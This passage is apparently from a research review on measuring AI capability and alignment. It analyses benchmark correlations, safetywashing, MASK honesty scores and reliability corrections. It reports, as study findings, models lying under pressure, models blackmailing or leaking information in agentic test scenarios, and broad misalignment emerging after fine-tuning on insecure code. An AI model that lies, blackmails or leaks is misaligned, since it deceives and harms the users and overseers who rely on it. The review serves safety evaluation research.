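Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. The score matrix covers 14 benchmarks but is only 42% full, and just 19 models have scores on all five main benchmarks. Among those 19, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark.

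After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, the first component still explained 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations between benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.71. A shared straight-line trend therefore doesn't fully explain the correlations. But the adjustment doesn't remove the whole effect of time, because Krakauer's growth curves for the best scores on MMLU and GPQA level off, and subtracting a straight line from them leaves a bend. If several benchmarks have a similar bend, their remaining scores will correlate because of it.

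Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell as developers began to specialise. This is based on separate analyses of four periods, using four benchmarks. The last column below gives the approximate average that four unrelated tests would produce with the same number of models:

| Period | Models | First component | Unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 72% |
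| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | about half |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | about half |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% | just over 60% |

With three models, the first component must explain at least half the variance, so 79% is weak evidence of a general factor. The 64% in the last period is also close to the share expected by chance. These two periods therefore aren't evidence that the share rose or fell.

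Krakauer also reports a second eigenvalue above 1 in the first and last periods, which would suggest a second factor. But the eigenvalues in that comparison are too large by a factor of n/(n − 1) for n models. The first period has three models and four tests, so the two possible components have a total variance of 4. The first component accounts for 79% of it, which leaves 0.84 for the second, not the reported 1.24. The correction lowers the last period's second eigenvalue from 1.88 to 1.41. The paper's parallel analysis, which uses the correct values, finds no second component in any sample large enough to test, and Krakauer treats the second factor as only suggestive.

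The two middle periods clearly have a general factor, but the fall from 92% to 80% is uncertain. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 with eight models to 0.73 with seven. For a single correlation, that difference would be less than one standard error. An average of six correlations is only slightly more precise when the benchmarks are so closely related.

Krakauer argues that the passage of time can't explain this fall because models within a period are only a few months apart. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, so general progress could have raised the correlations more in the earlier one. Scores were also higher in the later period, and correlations weaken when scores bunch near the maximum. Specialisation is a plausible cause of the fall, but these differences between the periods would produce the same pattern.

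Krakauer also argues for specialisation from the correlations that remain after the first component is removed. Seven of the ten turned negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. However, the five benchmarks have almost equal loadings, so subtracting the first component makes each model's five remaining scores add up to roughly zero. If those remainders have equal variances, their average correlation must be about −1/4, whether or not the models specialise.

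The differences between pairs of tests are more informative, and they are easier to see after adjusting the scores for release date. Two tests of step-by-step execution, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), correlate at 0.90. Two tests of harder reasoning, MATH and GPQA, correlate at 0.86, while GSM8K and GPQA correlate at only 0.47. These correlations suggest two narrower groups of abilities within the general pattern, but 19 models are too few to establish them.

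### Choosing an adjustment

The simplest adjustment predicts each test score from size, compute or date and correlates what is left over. Each of these removes something different:

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust for parameter count | Differences in model size | Amount and quality of training data, post-training, general progress over time |
| Adjust for training compute | Differences in size and amount of data | Data quality, efficiency, distillation, most post-training |
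| Adjust for release date | Average progress over time | Differences between large and small models of the same date |
| Compare models from one period | Most progress over time, without assuming a particular trend | Differences in size, compute and developer |

Models with similar parameter counts can differ greatly in training and ability. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B are almost the same size, but Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion, and their MMLU scores are 44% and 66%. Adjusting for parameter count leaves that whole gap as a difference in ability between equally large models. Adjusting for compute would remove some of it, but would still leave the gap between Phi-2 and Pythia-12B. Fitting a separate line for each family would remove that gap too, but it requires several model sizes per family and discards the differences between families.

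Release date is the easiest control variable to find, but adjusting for date alone doesn't distinguish a company's flagship from a small, cheap model released the same day. A study that includes both kinds of model should adjust for date and size together if it can. It should also allow for a curved trend and check whether the result depends on the trend's shape. With two dozen models, however, each extra term leaves less information for estimating the correlations between abilities.

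Comparing models from one period avoids having to choose a curve, but a short period may contain only a few models. It also covers a narrower range of ability, which lowers correlations even when the abilities are as closely connected as before. A weaker general factor among models from one year is therefore not enough to show that abilities have separated.

Researchers should keep scale in the analysis if they want to predict how the next, larger model will do, as Ruan and colleagues did, but remove its effect if they want to know whether two abilities go together for other reasons. Removing the effect of scale is often impossible for closed models, because developers don't publish the figures. Krakauer could find parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models, so a study of leading commercial systems will usually have to adjust for release date or compare models from a single period.

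## Testing whether a safety measure is distinct from capability

If more capable models do better on a safety test only because they are more capable, a developer can raise its models' safety scores without doing any safety work. Researchers therefore need to check whether the test measures anything other than capability.

### What "distinct" can mean

Calling safety distinct from capability may mean only that the two aren't perfectly correlated. A stronger claim is that safety scores help predict something that capability scores don't, such as how often a model leaks private data. Developers usually care most about whether they can change one without changing the other.

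The correlation between a safety measure and capability is not enough to determine whether the two are distinct. If every company doubled its safety work whenever it doubled its training compute, safety and capability would be almost perfectly correlated, even though any company could change one alone. Conversely, two noisy tests of the same ability will be imperfectly correlated even though they measure only one thing.

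A correlation study can address the first claim if it establishes how noisy the scores are, and the second if it also measures capability well. Only an experiment can show that a developer can change safety and capability separately. A correlation study can at most find models with similar capability but very different safety scores, which would show that capability doesn't determine the safety score.

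### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, carried out the first large comparison of safety tests with capability. They define safetywashing as presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Score each model on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescale each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
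2. Use PCA to combine the 12 scores into a capability composite, one number for each model's general ability. Among 26 chat models, the first component explained 70.8% of the variance.
3. Turn each safety score so that higher means safer, and calculate its rank correlation with the composite.

They call correlations below 0.40 low. For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American admissions exams, correlate at about 0.82. Their own capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

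| What the test measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Ethical conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of social bias | BBQ (ambiguous questions) | −0.37 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
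| | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Resistance to misleading or altered text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| | AdvGLUE | 0.66 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three attack methods | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study were highly correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to follow capability while tests of conduct may not, but they warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring the correlation. The correlation can vary even within one benchmark. On BBQ, which tests for bias, it is −0.37 when the questions don't contain enough information to answer and 0.77 when they do, because the task then becomes ordinary reading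 comprehension.

A safety score that has a strong negative correlation with capability also contains little information beyond capability. For example, WMDP gives a higher safety score to models that know less about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so it is largely a knowledge test with the sign reversed. A company can't use it for safetywashing, though, because a more capable model usually gets a worse score.

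The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right a share p of the time:

Brier score = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

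Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is always 80% confident and right 95% of the time is badly calibrated, but it gets a better score of 0.07 because it is more accurate. Among the chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while performance on a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

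Wang and colleagues found a similar difference with R-Judge. Specificity, which measures accuracy only on harmless transcripts, correlated weakly with MMLU. Balanced accuracy, which also includes accuracy on unsafe transcripts, correlated with MMLU at 0.71. Whether R-Judge counts as independent of capability therefore depends on which score the researcher uses.

### What the correlations depend on

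Stronger models tend to be newer, and developers may have done more safety work on newer models. A correlation between safety and capability could then result from the history of AI development rather than from the safety test itself. A researcher could also lower the correlation by including more weak models with heavy safety training.

In reply to this objection, the *Safetywashing* team agreed that the correlations depend on their choice of models and capability tests, and said they didn't claim the correlations would hold for stronger models or new safety methods. They see the correlations as a starting point for finding safety problems that won't disappear as models grow, and think the method works best among models trained with similar techniques. In the paper, Ren and colleagues recommend reassessing safety benchmarks regularly as training changes.

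The correlation between a safety measure and capability can even change sign. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text, but still larger models later did better. The sign may also have changed for jailbreak results. Their correlations with capability were all negative in *Safetywashing*, but Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.08 among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and +0.34 after they expanded the set to 41 models. The two studies used different jailbreaks, and the change within the second study could be due to chance.

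The 26 chat models varied widely in size, from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Correlations would probably be weaker among models of similar ability, so a benchmark that mostly measures capability across that range could still be useful for choosing between two leading models.

### Low correlations and noisy tests

A test that gives random scores doesn't measure safety, but it will have almost no correlation with capability. Researchers therefore need to show that a safety test is reliable before treating a low correlation as evidence that it is distinct from capability. Suppose a safety test's true correlation with capability is 0.8, but only a quarter of the variance in its scores is stable. Even with a perfect measure of capability, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.40, which is the threshold for "low".

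Having few models also adds uncertainty. Discrim-Eval's observed correlation with capability was 0.33, and with 26 independent models, a correlation of that size has a 95% interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.64. Discrim-Eval could be unrelated to capability or almost as closely related to it as AdvGLUE appears to be, and a fixed threshold of 0.40 doesn't account for this range.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets a more demanding standard by requiring both convergent validity, which is evidence that a test agrees with other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity, which is evidence that it differs from tests of other properties. A test that gives random scores can pass the discriminant check, but it will fail the convergent one.

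Their method is to measure at least two properties in at least two different ways. Suppose an AI judge and a group of people each grade the same models for honesty and refusal. The true correlation between the two properties is 0.3. The judge's general taste accounts for 40% of the variance in its grades, while the people's taste accounts for only 10% in theirs. The properties themselves account for 50% and 70%, and the rest is noise:

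| | Honesty (AI) | Refusal (AI) | Honesty (people) | Refusal (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (AI) | (0.90) | | | |
| Refusal (AI) | 0.55 | (0.90) | | |
| Honesty (people) | 0.59 | 0.18 | (0.80) | |
| Refusal (people) | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.31 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that these should be the highest in the table. The two correlations of 0.59 show convergent validity, because the AI judge and the people broadly agree about each property. They are much higher than the 0.18 between different properties graded in different ways, which is evidence of discriminant validity.

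But a researcher who used only the AI judge would see a correlation of 0.55 between honesty and refusal, nearly twice the true value. Dividing 0.18 by 0.59 recovers the true value of about 0.3, which is possible only because the study used a second grading method.

To test whether alignment is distinct from capability, a researcher could add capability to the table as another property and measure it in both formats. If safety and capability correlate highly only when both are measured with multiple-choice questions, the correlation probably comes from the shared format.

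The method also requires researchers to decide beforehand which tests should agree, and this can be difficult. Wang and colleagues had seven AI models sort tests into categories from neutral descriptions. When the categories were "risk recognition" and "harm blocking", six of the seven put the test for avoiding blackmail and leaks under "risk recognition". When a third category was added, six of the seven put it under "harm blocking". A low correlation between that test and AgentHarm could therefore count as a success or a failure, depending on how the researcher had classified the test.

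### Honesty and capability in MASK

TruthfulQA gives models credit for knowing the right answer, so it can't easily distinguish an ignorant model from a dishonest one. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate ignorance from dishonesty by comparing what a model asserts under pressure with what it otherwise appears to believe.

A typical MASK question asks a model to write something in which a false claim would be useful, such as a press statement. MASK also asks the model neutral questions about the same fact and, if the answers are consistent, treats them as the model's belief. An AI judge identifies the claim in each answer, and the model has lied if its claim under pressure contradicts its belief. Its honesty score is the share of questions on which it did not lie. A separate accuracy score measures whether its beliefs are true.

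In MASK, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.87 with training compute across 27 models, while honesty had a correlation of −0.60, meaning that honesty tended to fall as compute rose. Petrova and Burden nevertheless cite MASK as showing that honesty doesn't correlate with general capability.

Part of this result comes from the scoring. A model without a consistent belief can't lie under this definition, so ignorance raises its honesty score. Llama-3.2-1B had the lowest rates of both lying (13.1% of questions) and explicit honesty (13.9%). On the other 73%, it was evasive or had no clear belief. It scored 87%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was explicitly honest much more often than any other model, scored 73%.

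The published scores for 32 models show how much this matters. The table uses accuracy as a rough measure of capability:

| Way of scoring honesty | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Share of all questions without a lie | −0.70 |
| Share of all questions answered honestly | +0.21 |
| Honest answers as a share of honest answers and lies | −0.54 |

The first two correlations have opposite signs even though they come from the same answers. The third leaves out evasions and missing beliefs but is still clearly negative. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues likewise found a weaker but still negative correlation with compute after excluding questions on which a model had no belief. They also tried a stricter score that counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts. With the same exclusion, that score had no correlation with compute.

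Results differed for later models. *Smarter models lie less* compared scores from the public MASK leaderboard with scores on three capability benchmarks. The correlations were 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam (28 models), 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1 (26 models) and 0.47 with LiveBench (24 models). The interval for the Humanity's Last Exam correlation included zero. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had two or three entries in each comparison, raised the correlations to 0.32, 0.58 and 0.59, respectively.

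The sign may be reversed on the leaderboard partly because the leaderboard covers a different set of models. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, between 25% and 35% of each model's responses on it were evasive or lacked a clear belief, so the scoring rule gives no model as large an advantage as it gave Llama-3.2-1B. Some newer models also lied much less. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95%, compared with 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without it.

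The choice of questions could also have played a part. Contributors wrote them to make seven particular models lie, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the questions may suit those models' weaknesses better than the weaknesses of later models. Even so, newer models did not always score higher. Claude 3 Opus scored 79%, more than its successor Claude 3.5 Sonnet (72%), and an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly lower than the original.

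MASK is still a better test of honesty than a knowledge quiz. But the sign of its correlation with capability depends on which models are tested and on how the scoring handles cases where a model lacks the relevant knowledge, so neither the −0.60 nor the later positive correlations show a fixed relationship between honesty and capability.

### The correlation of 0.72

Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between their alignment component and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is higher than the average correlation of 0.68 between two capability benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. The comparison is a little unfair because the component and the index each average many tests, which removes noise and raises correlations. Still, it raises the possibility of the jangle fallacy, psychologists' term for the mistaken belief that two things differ because they have different names.

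Petrova and Burden instead emphasise that capability leaves nearly half of the variance in alignment unexplained. Besides the wide interval around 0.72, from about 0.39 to 0.88, this reading has the problem that noise also counts as unexplained variance. To estimate the correlation without noise, divide it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. They didn't report reliabilities from repeated testing, but if they were 0.9 and 0.8:

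0.72 / √(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.72 / 0.849 = 0.85

Capability would then account for 72% of the variance in alignment, leaving 28% unexplained. Dividing the ends of the interval by 0.849 gives 0.46 to 1.04. A correlation can't exceed 1, so under these assumptions the data don't rule out a perfect correlation. With better reliabilities of 0.98 and 0.95, the corrected estimate would be 0.75, leaving 44% unexplained. The researchers' conclusion therefore depends on reliabilities that nobody has measured.

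Unexplained variance could come from the judge's taste or from abilities the Epoch index doesn't cover, rather than from alignment. The correlation could arise partly because companies with more money invest more in both capability and safety.

The scores for individual models suggest that differences between companies are not the whole explanation. Alibaba's four models score higher as they get larger, from 3.31 to 3.77. Google's four rise from 3.59 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 4.00 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. But Mistral's Large model scores lowest of its three. So capability and alignment seem to rise together within some companies, though newer models may also have had more safety training.

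### Why adjusting for capability is not enough

Researchers often deal with capability by calculating a partial correlation, the correlation left between two scores after removing the part predictable from a third. For scores x and y and a capability composite z, the formula is:

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

This removes only the effect of the composite, which is an imperfect measure of capability. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. The two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. Someone with only the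 ratings might conclude that ice cream sales helped predict deaths for some reason other than heat.

The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose an honesty score and a refusal score each correlate at 0.8 with true capability and have nothing else in common. They will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the capability composite also correlates at 0.8 with true capability, and its errors are unrelated to the others, each score will correlate with the composite at 0.64. After adjustment:

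partial r = (0.64 − 0.64²) / (1 − 0.64²) = 0.2304 / 0.5904 = 0.39

A researcher could easily take this 0.39 as evidence of an alignment property separate from capability, but there is no such property in the example. The leftover correlation shrinks only slowly as the composite improves:

| Composite's correlation with true capability | Partial correlation left over |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 0.39 |
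| 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 1.00 | 0 |

The effect could produce a general factor among behaviours that have only capability in common. If 37 behaviours all had this relation to capability, every pair would still correlate at 0.39 after adjustment. The first component would then have an eigenvalue of 1 + 36 × 0.39 = 15.0 and explain 41% of the variance.

A safety test can also improve predictions without measuring something distinct from capability. If the outcome in the example were success at customer service instead of the refusal score, the "honesty" score would still predict it after adjustment for the composite, because the score contains information about capability that the composite missed. A second noisy capability test would do the same. Westfall and Yarkoni criticise the inference that two measures reflect different properties because each adds to the prediction, which they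 call the "argument for separable constructs".

Adding more models makes the mistake more likely, because the estimate becomes more precise but converges on the wrong value. With a leftover correlation of 0.39, a study of 24 independent models would produce a statistically significant result about 45% of the time. This rises to about 80% with 50 models and about 98% with 100.

A researcher who knows the composite's reliability can correct the adjustment by dividing r_xz × r_yz and the two squared correlations in the formula by that reliability. Here the reliability is 0.8² = 0.64, and 0.64 − 0.4096/0.64 = 0, which is the right answer. But if the researcher wrongly assumed a reliability of 0.9, the corrected value would still be 0.34. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation modelling, which represents capability as an unobserved variable behind several tests and can account for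 error in each. With two dozen models, repeating the correction for a range of plausible reliabilities is usually more realistic.

High reliability alone isn't enough, however. Wang and colleagues' composite averages MMLU and GPQA, and splitting either test into halves gives a reliability of at least 0.96, so the composite measures knowledge precisely. It can still be a poor measure of planning or tool use, and safety scores adjusted for it may still reflect much of a model's ability as an agent.

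### Knowledge, task success and misaligned acts

Wang and colleagues compared this knowledge composite with two tests of how models behaved as agents. The first, τ²-bench, measured how many of 40 retail customer-service tasks a model completed. The second was the set of blackmail and leaking scenarios. Across the 20 models with scores on both, knowledge correlated at +0.60 with task success and −0.41 with avoiding misaligned acts. The gap between these correlations was about 1.0, with an interval of 0.49 to 1.48, and it stayed at 0.90 or more when they left out any one developer's models.

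This is good evidence that, among these models, those that knew more tended to do better at customer service but not to behave better in the scenarios. It is weaker evidence that knowledge makes models misbehave. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding misaligned acts was −0.44 among all 21 original models with scores on that test, but −0.16 after the researchers expanded the panel to 40. The interval for the larger panel runs from −0.54 to +0.22. Noise in the scenario test doesn't explain the weak correlation, since correcting for the test's reliability of 0.70 would change it only to about −0.19.

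The expanded panel's different mix of developers doesn't seem to explain the change either. When the researchers drew sets of 21 models from the expanded panel to match the original mix, the typical correlation was −0.17. Newer models may behave differently, or the original models may have been unusual by chance. The researchers did not repeat the customer-service test, so it isn't known whether the contrast with task success would have remained.

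They also tested whether safety scores predicted task success beyond knowledge, and none clearly did. The adjusted correlations were −0.09 for R-Judge specificity, +0.16 for InjecAgent and −0.23 for AgentHarm. These results are consistent with discriminant validity, but the interval for AgentHarm runs from −0.79 to +0.23 when they resample developers. They acknowledge that failing to detect a relation in so few models doesn't establish that the tests are distinct from task ability.

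The best evidence of convergent validity is the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm safety and jailbreak resistance after adjusting for knowledge. Resampling developers gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Imperfect adjustment is unlikely to explain the correlation, because knowledge was almost uncorrelated with jailbreak resistance in that panel (0.08). Both tests used OpenAI graders, but replacing the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate graded by Google's Gemini still gave a correlation of 0.67, so a shared grader is probably not the main reason.

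Safety on AgentHarm correlated at only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. This suggests that refusing to help with harm differs from not initiating it, though resampling developers gives an interval for the difference between the two correlations that just touches zero. The 0.72 correlation is therefore evidence that two tests of harmful compliance measure something in common, but not that either measures safety in general.

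### Models with similar capability

Differences between models with similar knowledge are easier to interpret than an adjusted correlation. In the expanded panel, o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar knowledge scores but avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively. Each model made 100 decisions, so the standard error of each rate is at most five percentage points, far too small to explain these gaps. Knowledge therefore doesn't determine how a model behaves on this test.

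In a sample of 33 models from seven developers, Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge and estimated that the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in ranks for avoiding misaligned acts and 57% for resisting jailbreaks. These estimates don't show that company policy caused the differences, since the companies' models may also differ in abilities that MMLU and GPQA don't measure.

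Within developers, the relation between knowledge and safety varied widely:

| Developer | Models | Knowledge and resisting jailbreaks | Knowledge and avoiding misaligned acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | +0.80 | −0.90 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.67 | +0.71 |
| Google | 4 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.64 | +0.59 |
| Weighted average | 30 | +0.26 | −0.14 |

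With four models, three quarters of all possible orderings give a rank correlation of at least 0.4 in one direction or the other, so the figures for Meta, Google and Mistral are weak evidence even when the correlations are large. Anthropic's models also scored near the maximum on both tests, which leaves little variation to explain. The averages near zero could result from a positive relation at Anthropic and OpenAI offsetting a negative one elsewhere, so they don't show that knowledge and safety are unrelated in every company.

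Alibaba's more knowledgeable models resisted jailbreaks better but were more likely to blackmail or leak information. If that pattern held in more models, whether safety is distinct from capability would depend on the kind of behaviour, even within one company, and researchers would have to test each kind separately.

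## What a factor means and whether training can test it

Suppose a study has many unrelated models, reliable tests and several judges, and still finds one strong factor among its alignment tests. The factor summarises the correlations but doesn't show what causes them. At least four explanations fit the same data, and they predict different results when a developer trains a model on one property alone.

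### Four explanations for the same correlations

Take honesty, refusal of harmful requests, privacy protection and fairness, and suppose that every pair correlates at 0.5.

Spearman's kind of explanation is that the models differ in how much they have of a single disposition, and every test has a loading of 0.71 on that disposition.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any single cause. If behaviour depends on 1,000 small, unrelated components, such as a habit of checking facts, and each test draws on a random 500 of them, any two tests will share about 250 components. That is half of what each test uses, so the two will correlate at about 0.5.

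Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that human abilities start out unrelated and strengthen one another as they develop. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier. In a simple version for AI, each of four properties has its own independent source and also gains 0.16 points for every point of each of the other three. The properties again correlate at 0.5.

The last explanation is that some developers work hard on all four properties and others on none, and that this difference in effort accounts for half the variance in every test.

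Epoch AI draws a similar contrast for capabilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, and a developer can only raise that ability or fail to. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that developers haven't trained for, but outsiders don't know what the training data contain.

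The explanations are easier to tell apart if a developer trains one property and measures the others:

| Explanation | Change in each other property when training raises honesty by 1 point |
|---|---|
| One disposition | 1, if training changes the disposition |
| Overlapping components | 0.5, if training changes all of honesty's components equally |
| Properties that strengthen one another | 0.24, after the effects settle |
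| Developers who work on everything | 0 |

The 0.24 rise includes indirect effects. Each other property gains 0.16 directly from honesty, plus 0.16 times the rise in each of the remaining two, so its total rise is 0.16 × (1 + 2 × 0.24) ≈ 0.24.

If training a model to be honest changes no other property, a single disposition could still exist, because the model may have learned only something specific to the honesty test. If other properties do change, developer effort can't be the whole explanation. Telling the other three explanations apart requires looking at the pattern of changes. If there is a single disposition, training any property should change each test score in proportion to that test's loading on the factor. If the properties have overlapping components, training one should have larger effects on those that share more components with it. If the properties strengthen one another,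 training one can affect a second much more than training the second affects the first.

### Differences between models and changes within one

Most factor analyses compare different models, but a developer wants to know what will change in one model. Suppose a researcher scores three models for honesty and tact under three different prompts:

| Model | Usual prompt | Prompt asking for bluntness | Prompt asking for gentleness |
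|---|---|---|---|
| A | honesty 3, tact 3 | honesty 4, tact 2 | honesty 2, tact 4 |
| B | honesty 5, tact 5 | honesty 6, tact 4 | honesty 4, tact 6 |
| C | honesty 7, tact 7 | honesty 8, tact 6 | honesty 6, tact 8 |

The models' average scores for honesty and tact correlate at +1, so a factor analysis of the averages would find a single factor of good character, but the two scores correlate at −1 within each model. Pooling all nine results gives a correlation of 0.6, which describes neither relationship. If the three columns are stages of training, later models may likewise be both more honest and more tactful than earlier ones, even though every extra round of honesty training makes a given model less tactful.

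*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao et al., 2026) measured how far models' habits carry over between situations. The study used 27,803 records of 80 models working as agents on 12 kinds of task, and calculated 318 features, such as how often a model states a plan or writes "we". After adjustment for task and scaffold, 179 features were stable within a kind of task. Only 118 of those also ranked the models similarly across tasks, even though the threshold for similarity was an average correlation of just 0.3.

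They then kept the 79 features for which differences between models accounted for at least 10% of the variance. Up to 90% of a kept feature's variance could therefore come from differences between runs of the same model. Factor analysis of the models' averages on these features gave six factors, including planfulness and talkativeness. These factors describe how models differ on average, so they may not explain why the same model plans carefully in one run and not in the next.

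### Whether a factor predicts behaviour

If a factor is more than a pattern in one set of tests, it should predict something outside that set. Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The 25 models came from 17 developers, and each answered 300 questionnaire items 30 times. The items covered behaviour typical of AI models, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, so questions written for humans couldn't explain the result.

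The analysis gave five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. All five were excellent by the usual internal standards, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 and nearly the same loadings in both halves of the data. Leaving out one developer at a time changed little, except that the verbosity factor depended heavily on OpenAI's four models.

Contreras then gave each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, and had 151 people rate a sample of the answers for the same five traits. Three AI judges rated all 2,500 answers. The people's and judges' ratings of the models correlated at 0.51 on average, so the models differed visibly. The questionnaire scores correlated with the people's ratings at only 0.09 (interval −0.07 to 0.18). For example, Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire answers described it as slightly less guarded than average, but people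 rated it as much more guarded.

| Factor | Questionnaire and people | Questionnaire and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the gap for guardedness, because people rated that trait most consistently. Verbosity is a possible exception, but the interval for its correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). With 25 models, the individual correlations are too imprecise to rule out moderate relations for every factor. The low average correlation is better evidence that the factors mainly describe how models answer questionnaires. The models' rankings were also unrelated across two question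 formats that covered the same tendencies.

A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges could miss this, because they would have found a respectable correlation of 0.53 for Responsiveness. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that their behavioural factors correlated only weakly with models' self-reported human personality traits (mean absolute correlation 0.11).

Factors built from behaviour can do better, but not necessarily by much. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests. They repeatedly left out one test, extracted the first principal component from the other 32, and used it to predict the models' ranking on the missing test. The average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.29, or 0.17 after adjusting for capability.

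In that set of models, the average correlation between tests was 0.11, and the first component explained 28% of the variance. Across nine developers, Petrova and Burden found an average correlation of 0.54 and a first component that explained 60%. The general factor mostly disappears within one company, as we would expect if differences between developers had produced it. But the two studies used different tests, and OpenAI's models may simply vary less.

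Even the 28% may be partly due to chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared it with shuffled scores, which gave at most about 21%, but shuffling treats 13 closely related models as independent. If they carry only as much information as eight independent models, chance alone would produce a first component that explains about a quarter of the variance.

### Harmful training that spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models also began to behave badly when asked general questions unrelated to code. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. The educational result suggests that the context mattered as well as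 the code itself.

Developer effort can't explain this result, because the researchers changed one behaviour and others changed with it. A single disposition would explain it well, but overlap could also explain it, if writing insecure code uses components that many other kinds of misbehaviour share.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) looked for the common cause inside the models. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Subtracting the average activations for good answers from those for bad ones gives a direction, which researchers can add or remove to change the model's behaviour. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converged on the same direction.

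Researchers have also found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task if training penalises it for moving away from its original outputs. Learning to misbehave more generally fitted the training data better and was more stable. These findings are some of the best evidence that the misbehaviours have a common cause. They also show that training tends to produce the misbehaviours together, but that a developer can prevent this.

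However, the convergence depends on the datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code.

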